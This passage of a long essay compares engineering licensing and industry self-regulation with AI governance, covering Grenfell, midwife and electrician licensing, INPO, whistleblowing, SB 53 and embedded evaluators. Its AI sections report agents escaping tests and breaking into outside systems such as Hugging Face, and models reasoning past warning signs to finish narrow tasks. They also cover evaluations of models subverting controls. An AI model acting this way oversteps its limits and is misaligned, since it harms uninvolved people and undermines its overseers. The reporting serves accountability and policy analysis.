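The government had promised a public consultation in 2026 on the details of regulating fire engineers, but the September report does not mention it. The report also corrects ministers' earlier false claim that developers already had to submit a fire safety strategy for high-risk buildings.

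A new law on fire engineers is due only between 2027 and 2029, "when parliamentary time allows", according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026). In February 2026 the ministry expected to complete 70% of the inquiry's recommendations by the end of the year. By September it had completed 30 of 61, or 49%.

Some of the delay is understandable, because if the law reserved fire safety strategies for registered engineers tomorrow, there would be too few engineers to do the work and building would stall. The government is offering universities £13 million to train more. Approvals from the Building Safety Regulator already took far longer than the 12-week target in 2025, which shows how a safety rule can delay building when there are too few qualified people to apply it.

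The government has refused to let the regulator certify products, arguing that this would create a conflict of interest, presumably because the regulator would then have to police its own decisions. But the existing certifiers also have a conflict, since manufacturers pay them. The ministry's alternative is to make certifiers obtain a licence and follow a statutory code.

It is still unclear how much power fire engineers themselves will have. The government may create a new regulator or expand an existing one, and it has not ruled out a professional body. The Institution of Fire Engineers' *A single construction regulator* acknowledges that the role of institutions like the IFE is unsettled.

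### Failure or correction?

These cases can be read as failures of self-regulation, because both regulators acted late and under outside pressure. The OIQ had the power to investigate engineers throughout the years when firms were dividing up Montreal's contracts, and PEO had the power to require continuing education long before a roof collapsed.

The other reading is that outsiders corrected self-regulation and it survived in a stricter form. This fits what governments did somewhat better, since they seem to find it hard to regulate expert work without the experts' help. Quebec could have abolished the OIQ but handed back control after less than three years. British Columbia put a superintendent above its regulators but left engineers in the majority on their own council. Even Britain, which has no tradition of licensing engineers, asked fire engineers to define competence and now wants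 to create a profession with legal powers.

But an institution can survive without protecting anyone, and having an overseer doesn't guarantee protection either. Quebec's Office des professions, which had existed since the 1970s, did not stop a scheme that ran for years under its supervision, and it began following the OIQ closely only after the scandal was public. The council's inspectors and the ministry performed badly in the Grenfell case, so it doesn't suggest that governments would do better alone.

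The threat of intervention by an overseer may do more good than intervention itself. After Quebec's decision, Alberta's engineering regulator, APEGA, told members in its *PEG Magazine* (2016) that it was "closely monitoring" events while it improved its own methods. PEO commissioned its critical review two years later. Both regulators had kept their powers but could see that they might lose them.

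It is much harder to tell whether the public is safer, because the available results mostly measure activity. Quebec's engineers face faster discipline, Ontario's take more courses, and, by the ministry's count, English local regulators issued 124% more formal notices in a year, but none of this shows that fewer buildings or dams are dangerous.

Disasters are too rare for counting them to answer the question soon. If a province averaged one collapse like Elliot Lake every twenty years, it would have about a 61% chance of getting through the next ten years without one (e^(−10/20) ≈ 0.61), even if the reforms achieved nothing.

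Repairs to dangerous cladding are easier to count. By the end of July 2026, the UK government was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall with unsafe cladding, and owners or developers had finished repairs on 1,833 of them, or 39%. These repairs reduce the danger to residents and could go ahead without a licence for fire engineers.

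## What studies have measured about licensing and self-regulation

Economists have measured what licensing laws changed for midwives, dentists and electricians, but have hardly studied engineers.

### Midwives and maternal deaths, 1900 to 1940

The best evidence that a licence can save lives comes from childbirth. In 1900, most American women gave birth at home with a single doctor or midwife, and only eight states required midwives to hold a licence. Over the next forty years, childbirth killed about 650 women per 100,000 births in the average state. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry from one patient to the next.

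Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used the gradual spread of midwifery laws as a natural experiment. Twenty-two states began to require licences between 1900 and 1940, and 18 of them had death records from both before and after. From 1,296 yearly state records, the economists estimated:

ln(M) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂X + v + w + ε

M is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 births in a given state and year, and L is 1 if midwives there needed a licence and 0 if they did not. X is other measured influences, such as the number of doctors. v accounts for lasting differences between states, and w for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. ε is random error. β₁ therefore measures how deaths changed in states that passed a law, compared with the change elsewhere in the same years.

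In the version with the most controls, β₁ was −0.077. Since e^(−0.077) ≈ 0.93, the laws cut maternal deaths by about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 12%. Midwives attended perhaps 40% of births before the First World War, so the reduction among their patients would have been about 18%.

The result held up under several checks. Deaths were not already falling faster in these states before the laws. Tetanus and other infections unrelated to childbirth did not decline with the laws, as they should have if general improvements in hygiene were the cause. The effect also appeared larger in cities, where enforcement was stricter. A separate analysis of 539 towns and cities gave less stable estimates, with reductions of 19% to 22% at first but only 6.7% once the economists let each city follow its own trend.

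Training midwives may have mattered more than keeping people out of the profession. The number of professional midwives did not fall, and in eight of the 18 states a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even the least demanding laws reduced deaths by about 5%. A free course on clean hands and danger signs might have reduced deaths as much, though fewer midwives might have attended it.

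Doctors are a less encouraging example. Most states licensed them by 1900, yet studies from the period found that mothers died more often with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Doctors may have had harder cases, but they also overused forceps and attended births after seeing patients with infectious diseases. Licensing could not correct dangerous habits that the profession considered good practice.

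Anderson and colleagues chose to study midwives because one person had sole responsibility for the patient and the outcome was soon known. Neither is true of most engineering. Many people work on a building, and it may stand for decades before a mistake makes it collapse.

Making an existing licence harder to get has shown much less benefit. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) found that Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, though basic dental work cost more in strict states. The results of modern midwifery laws also differ from those of the early ones. The economist Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 in states that began to license midwives who were not nurses, which gave mothers more choice. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. But the change mainly affected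 low-risk pregnancies, in which a small benefit or harm would be hard to detect.

### Electricians and electrocutions

Friedman warned that a shortage of doctors could drive patients to untrained people, and his warning applies to other trades too. In *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, Svorny (1997) adds that customers may do the work themselves.

In the standard example, Carroll and Gaston (1981) compared American states and found more accidental electrocutions where the rules for electricians were stricter. In *Electrician Licensing In Missouri*, written for a think tank that opposes such licensing, Stokes attributes this to amateurs who do their own wiring because electricians cost too much. The size of the effect is less clear. Living Economics, a teaching website, says strict states had up to ten times as many electrocutions, but that number may come from a 1977 *Business Week* article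 the site also cites.

Carroll and Gaston's comparison is weak evidence that strict rules cause more electrocutions. States with strict rules may have had older wiring or more farms, or may have tightened their rules because so many people were being electrocuted. Power lines and faulty appliances also electrocute people, regardless of who wired the house. The explanation about amateurs is plausible, but this comparison cannot confirm it.

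A later study, *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction* (2010), had better data on a different group, the electricians themselves. It used confidential federal records of injuries and deaths and found that licensing had little influence on either. Electricians' injury rate fell by about 63% between 1992 and 2007, while the number of states with statewide licensing rose from 38 to 45, but new federal safety standards in the mid-1990s are a likelier cause of that fall than licensing. The study did not cover the people who lived in the buildings, whom the licence is mainly supposed to protect.

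Engineering has a similar problem, since the owner of an old building can put off hiring an engineer to look at a leaking roof.

### What customers gain

In a 1990 review for the Federal Trade Commission, Cox and Foster concluded that licensing often raised prices and that many restrictions did not appear to improve quality. Newer studies with far more data have mostly found the same. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a website where people hire tradespeople to work on their homes. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition, but customers were no more satisfied. The study's main weakness is that customers may be satisfied with work that has hidden defects, such as wiring that starts a fire ten years later.

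Svorny complained in 1997 that no study had calculated the net gain from licensing. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2019), Kleiner and Soltas attempted a similar calculation for occupations that some states license more heavily than others. They estimated that licensing destroyed about 12% of the value that workers and customers got from an occupation. Customers did seem to think they were getting something better, since their greater willingness to pay offset about 80% of the price increase.

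That calculation counts only benefits that customers will pay for, so it leaves out the safety of anyone else, such as people who live below a dam. The 12% loss is a reasonable argument against licensing florists, but it is weak evidence against licensing the engineers who design dams.

### Engineers: pay, hours and a missing study

In *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018) scored each state's licensing requirements and used census data on civil, electrical and industrial engineers to compare the strictest states with the others from 2001 to 2012. Hourly pay was about 2% higher in the strictest states. After they adjusted for differences between the engineers, states and years, the gap shrank to 0.7%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Working hours were 0.9% longer, but neither this difference nor the adjusted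 pay gap was statistically significant.

The main weakness is that the census data did not show which engineers held a licence. In a separate survey, only 31% of civil engineers and 9% of electrical engineers had one in 2012, so the average could hide an advantage for licence holders. Hur and colleagues conclude that the regulation of engineers is "too diffuse" to affect pay or hours.

One version of the study's analysis appears to show that requiring a professional exam lowers pay by about 10%. This is hard to believe because only Ohio and Arkansas changed that rule during the period. The study also lists twelve states, including New Jersey and Washington, as having no such exam, although McGuirt reports that every board had been using one since 1984.

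The small effects fit Law and Kim's finding that the early licensing laws did not slow the profession's growth.

No published study appears to have measured whether engineering licences reduce structural collapses or industrial accidents. The steamboat regressions come closest, but those licences covered the people who ran the engines and were introduced together with pressure tests. Recent research on licensing still tends to be about money. For example, *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) studies how licensing affects the distribution of pay.

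The effect of licensing is hard to measure partly because every state has licensed engineers since 1947, which leaves no state without a law to compare. Exemptions vary, so researchers could compare gas accidents in Virginia, which narrowed its exemption in 2020, with accidents in states that did not. But one state has too few accidents for a clear comparison. If a state averaged one serious gas accident a year and a new law halved the risk, it should have about five accidents over ten years instead of ten. Without any improvement, it would still have a 7% chance of recording five or fewer, so even a halving of the risk might take more than a decade to show up clearly.

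### Chemical companies: Responsible Care

Industry self-regulation is easier to study in one respect, because factories report their pollution every year. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada. Member companies had to commit to codes on issues such as pollution and plant safety. In the 1990s they assessed their own progress, and the association is not known to have expelled any company for breaking the codes.

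*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that factories must report to the federal government, weighted by each chemical's toxicity and adjusted for factory size and industry. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures they improved more slowly. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than others in their line of business. They may have joined because membership offered a better reputation with little risk of punishment.

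The companies estimated their own emissions, and those that joined Responsible Care may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for these differences and got a worse result for the programme. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

The same two economists found, however, that membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 69%, or roughly three fewer a year for every 100 plants. That is a surprisingly large effect for a programme without outside inspectors, and the estimate depends on the economists having correctly modelled why companies joined. The two results can both be true, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. The programme may have helped companies to do what was already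 in their interest.

### Nuclear operators: INPO

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote the main account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' fear that one more serious accident at any plant could end the industry.

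Every nuclear operator joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spent about two weeks observing each plant and then rated it. INPO showed the ratings to all the chief executives at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run company had to sit among peers who knew about it. A poor rating could also raise the company's insurance premiums. A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backed INPO and could close a plant.

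Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, shows how much the government's power to close a plant mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but the embarrassment had little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left.

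American reactors became much more reliable, with automatic emergency shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the end of the 1990s. But since every operator had joined INPO, there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the companies had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Rees relied on interviews and documents, which are good evidence of how INPO influenced managers but cannot show how many accidents it prevented.

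Both INPO and the NRC also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor, leaving a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. Outsiders have trouble judging INPO's work because it keeps its plant evaluations confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from the public. Secrecy may make operators more candid with INPO, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from seeing its rating.

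### Why one programme did more than the other

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked a company | The company itself | INPO staff and people from other operators |
| Cost of doing badly | Very little | Embarrassment in front of other chief executives, higher premiums |
| Government's role | Regulated pollution but did not enforce the codes | Could close a plant |
| Could a company stay out? | Yes | Not in practice |

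Outside inspection and real penalties are more likely explanations for the difference. Fear of sharing the blame for someone else's disaster cannot explain it, because both industries had just been through one. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes and concluded that such programmes tend to attract the worse polluters unless members face explicit sanctions. Britain's boiler insurers also fit the pattern. They sent their own inspectors and could refuse cover, but most boiler owners did not insure with them.

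There are still few cases, and the two main ones differ in other ways. INPO had only a few dozen members, most of them local monopolies with little to lose by sharing what they knew, while chemical companies were more numerous and competed with one another. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of INPO's success came from its design and how much from the industry it served. The case for inspection backed by a regulator is fairly strong, because at Peach Bottom the same company ignored the inspectors but responded to the regulator. There is much less evidence that an industry of competing companies could copy the rest of INPO's design.

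Offshore oil could have provided a test. After the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster, a presidential commission recommended in 2011 that oil companies create a safety institute modelled on INPO, though it recognised that oil companies competed more fiercely than nuclear operators and guarded their technology. The commission wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, but the companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety within it.

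## What AI developers have instead of a licence, 2017 to 2026

No law requires a personal licence to train AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, decide whom to hire, and no board can bar a careless engineer from moving to another company. The field relies instead on ethics principles, employees who object, outside evaluators and a few recent laws. Engineers tried most of these earlier, with mixed results.

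### Principles, certificates and an oath

In January 2017 a group of AI researchers met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on 23 principles, including cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners on safety and strict controls on systems that could improve themselves. More than a thousand researchers signed the list, but it had no procedure for complaints against signatories. Many similar statements followed. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) put the number of such initiatives at 84 or more.

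Individuals can also earn a voluntary certificate. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™* describes a scheme for professionals and organisations that covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These topics are more relevant to a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants than to a company whose model might break into computer systems.

Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, has proposed an oath for AI engineers named after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who warns that people could lose control of AI. Engineers would promise not to "create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed" (Suskind, 2025, *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*). Like the oath that Canadian engineers take with their iron rings, it would have no legal force. It would also be hard to keep, because nobody can yet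 reliably check whether a frontier model will stay under control. Depending on how literally engineers took the words, they might have to resign or could carry on as before.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at Oxford, noticed that AI principles had come to resemble those of medical ethics, and argued that they would not work as well. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put their interests first. They have had centuries to work out what good practice is. Hospitals have committees and procedures for applying principles to particular patients, and a doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise. Mittelstadt thought AI developers had little comparable to any of this.

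Seven years later, the argument holds up best on individual accountability. Professional bodies such as IEEE and ACM can expel a member, who can still go on building AI. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis that found a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless an organisation makes it part of its culture and enforces it. This fits the experiment in which reading ACM's code did not measurably change programmers' choices.

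The point about methods holds up less well today. Since 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that describe how each company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what precautions it will take if it finds them. These are much more specific than a promise to be fair. But they began as industry self-regulation, and each company still writes and revises its own.

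Mittelstadt also wrote that companies and their employees owed their main duties to shareholders. This is no longer quite true of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, and the duty falls on directors, not on the engineers who train the models.

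Medicine may be the wrong profession to compare AI with, though. Engineers have no patients either, yet they adopted a duty to put the public first, so the lack of a patient does not prevent AI developers from becoming a profession. Mittelstadt's picture of medicine is also rather generous, given the leniency towards doctors that Allensworth found.

### Employees who objected

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, then published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons. Mittelstadt saw some hope in protests like these, but thought it unacceptable for the public to have to depend on the convictions of individual developers, who often suffer serious consequences for acting on them.

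The Maven protest succeeded partly because so many people took part. Google could not easily replace thousands of skilled staff, whereas the *Challenger* launch went ahead despite one engineer's refusal to sign. Even so, the Pentagon took the work elsewhere, including to the software company Palantir. Google dropped its self-imposed promise about weapons in February 2025, and nobody outside the company could hold it to that promise.

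Employees may also have less power in future. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a November report that Anthropic was using AI to develop its models significantly faster. If AI does more of the work, a company may find it easier to do without employees who object.

Employees who want to warn outsiders face a different problem: secrecy. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Sonia Katyal argued that because governments were reluctant to act and companies treated their algorithms as trade secrets, the public would have to rely partly on codes of conduct and protected whistleblowers. One of her examples was Christopher Wylie, who risked being sued for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he revealed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data.

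In May 2024 journalists discovered that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms. The next month 13 people published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

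### OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate. METR published its report in late August.

About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By October 2 Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that an internal investigation found they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI made its own statement a week later, after the three had published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

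*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

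Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company may have good reasons to punish leaks, and a researcher may honestly disagree about what counts as one. Engineers who lose their jobs in such a dispute do not necessarily get a public hearing either, since licensing boards do not decide employment cases. But a licensed engineer could at least point to a statutory duty to the public that the employer had not written, while the three researchers had only company policies and whistleblower law.

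### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one response to the "right to warn" letter. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of this law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their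 dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 goes beyond older whistleblower laws by covering reports of dangers that aren't illegal, which addresses the letter's main complaint. But the danger must pose a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The special protection leaves out contractors and most of the engineers who train models. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking.

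SB 53's list of people to whom an employee may safely report does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Going by the public accounts, the law would probably not protect a researcher whom a company dismissed for what he told METR. It also does not require anyone to speak up, whereas under the steamboat law of 1852 an engineer lost his licence if he failed to point out a defect to the inspectors.

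### Models in other people's systems

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. One outside contractor built all four tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

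Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests, and announced them on July 30. The search missed the fourth, from January, which staff found in August while gathering records for an outside review by METR that had not yet begun. Anthropic then searched some 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident. It deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer routinely gives models internet access in these tests. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems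 during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September 2026.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned their way past warning signs and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Researchers do not yet know how to reliably prevent this behaviour in models. Poor operational security is much more like the failures in the engineering record. In Lawrence, too, a routine job became dangerous because of a connection the plan did not account for. A technical code could require somebody to confirm that a test is offline before it starts, and an inspector could check that they had.

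### Who investigated, and whom they could punish

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days on site at OpenAI to study an incident that involved roughly 700 agents, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The NTSB spent about a year on the Merrimack Valley explosions and could legally demand evidence, while METR depended on OpenAI's invitation. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on September 30, according to METR.

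CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, among other things. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within weeks.

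| Investigator | Power over a company | Power over an individual |
|---|---|---|
| The companies themselves | Can change their own practices | Can dismiss an employee |
| METR and other outside evaluators | Can publish criticism, within agreed limits | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Can publish findings and give advice | None |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Can demand evidence and take the company to court | Can sometimes bind an executive with an order |
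| European Commission | Can fine it or restrict its models in the EU | None under the AI Act |

None of these bodies could stop an engineer from working on AI elsewhere. The FTC came closest when, after a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly, it imposed security duties on the chief executive that also applied at his future companies. But the FTC does not judge whether an engineer is competent. Prosecutors could in theory charge someone whose program broke into a computer system, but hacking laws generally require the person to have done so on purpose, and that would be hard to prove if the program acted unexpectedly.

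The European Commission has greater powers over the companies, but they may not apply. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue, according to The Next Web, that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like these. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) identifies a broader weakness in the Act, which leaves many details to technical standards and a voluntary code of practice. Companies help to write the standards and have wide discretion in applying them. The Act also assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor fit for agents that plan and adapt as they work.

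California's reporting rule also has a gap. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that harms only computers might qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Otherwise the company can choose whether to tell the state. Engineering regulators would recognise the problem, because a near miss often reveals the same fault as a disaster.

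### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. The six members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified.

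OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September, but the programme that followed was narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each working within an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

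Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. These limits matter because some of the most useful evidence in engineering disasters came from conversations, such as Boisjoly's warnings about the O-rings, which would not have appeared in a test result.

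OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for such work exist yet. It expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is still welcome, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. That is a fair judgment, but without any requirement, OpenAI is also free to end the programme. Both companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not create a legal duty to admit them.

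Anthropic compares its arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. The last point is the strongest. Bank examiners work for agencies that can enter a bank without its permission, order it to change and ban individual bankers from the industry, and METR has none of these powers.

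Even so, the critics underestimate what publication can do. METR's record is better than one would expect of a captive reviewer. It had already assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a separate review that March, METR (2026) drew on an unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report.

METR's most critical review so far came on October 20, 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's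 methods would detect the risk if it were higher. METR also said that examples missing from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Unlike INPO's ratings, this review is public, though readers have to trust METR about the missing examples. If Anthropic ignored the criticism, METR would have no regulator to back it up, whereas INPO had one at Peach Bottom.

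### State audits and the missing auditors

New York and Illinois are adding legal duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

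Compulsory audits would remove one weakness of the present arrangements, which is that companies can choose whether to be audited. They would not settle who is qualified to carry them out. AI auditors have no agreed test for whether a model is safe, whereas a boiler inspector could check a boiler against a detailed code and refuse to approve it.

Independent evaluators are also hard to find in a small field. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR has acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A large consulting firm would have fewer social ties to AI companies but would do more business with them. Accenture, for example, evaluates Anthropic and also has a partnership with it to sell Claude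 to businesses. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's business, but it has a reason to keep the relationship friendly.

Auditors can also create risks. An outside contractor built the tests from which Claude reached real systems, and a government institute ran the tests in which Mythos 5 did the same. METR says it had two notable security incidents earlier in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. These incidents are a good reason to set standards for outside auditors, though they don't make outside auditing a mistake.

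Britain has the most explicit plan to turn AI auditors into a profession. In September 2025 the government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which uses "assurance" to mean checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. It proposed that a group of experts and industry bodies write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills the work requires, with professional certification or registration to follow. The plan resembles the early stages of engineering's history, except that the people who check systems would qualify before the people who design them. But as long as the scheme was voluntary, a developer could still hire an auditor who had failed to qualify.

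Licensing auditors would not be enough by itself either. American accountants held state licences when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting such consulting and creating a board, overseen by a federal agency, that could inspect audit firms and bar individual auditors. No comparable body oversees AI auditors, and the first audits under the Illinois law are little more than a year away.

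## Proposals to license AI developers, and the objections

Britain's plan begins with the people who check AI systems, while Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to license the people who build them. In the law review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma proposes allowing only licensed engineers to build commercial AI products in the United States. These engineers would write their own technical and ethical standards and discipline one another, much as doctors do.

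### Sharma's argument

Sharma starts from the claim that AI does harm mainly because people build it badly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict the course of the disease. Researchers who examined 62 of these models found none fit for clinical use, though some hospitals were already using such tools. Reviewers blamed basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them. Sharma classes these errors as technical, as distinct from ethical errors such as building a system that nobody should build or training a chatbot on a forum full of bigotry.

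The next step in the argument is that customers can't fix this problem. A hospital can't tell whether a model works by inspecting it, and the developer earns more by releasing it early. The people a model harms are often not customers.

Sharma then argues that governments and courts cannot manage alone. Regulators revise rules slowly and cannot match AI companies' salaries. Injured people struggle to show a harm that courts recognise and to prove what caused it. They may also run into Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

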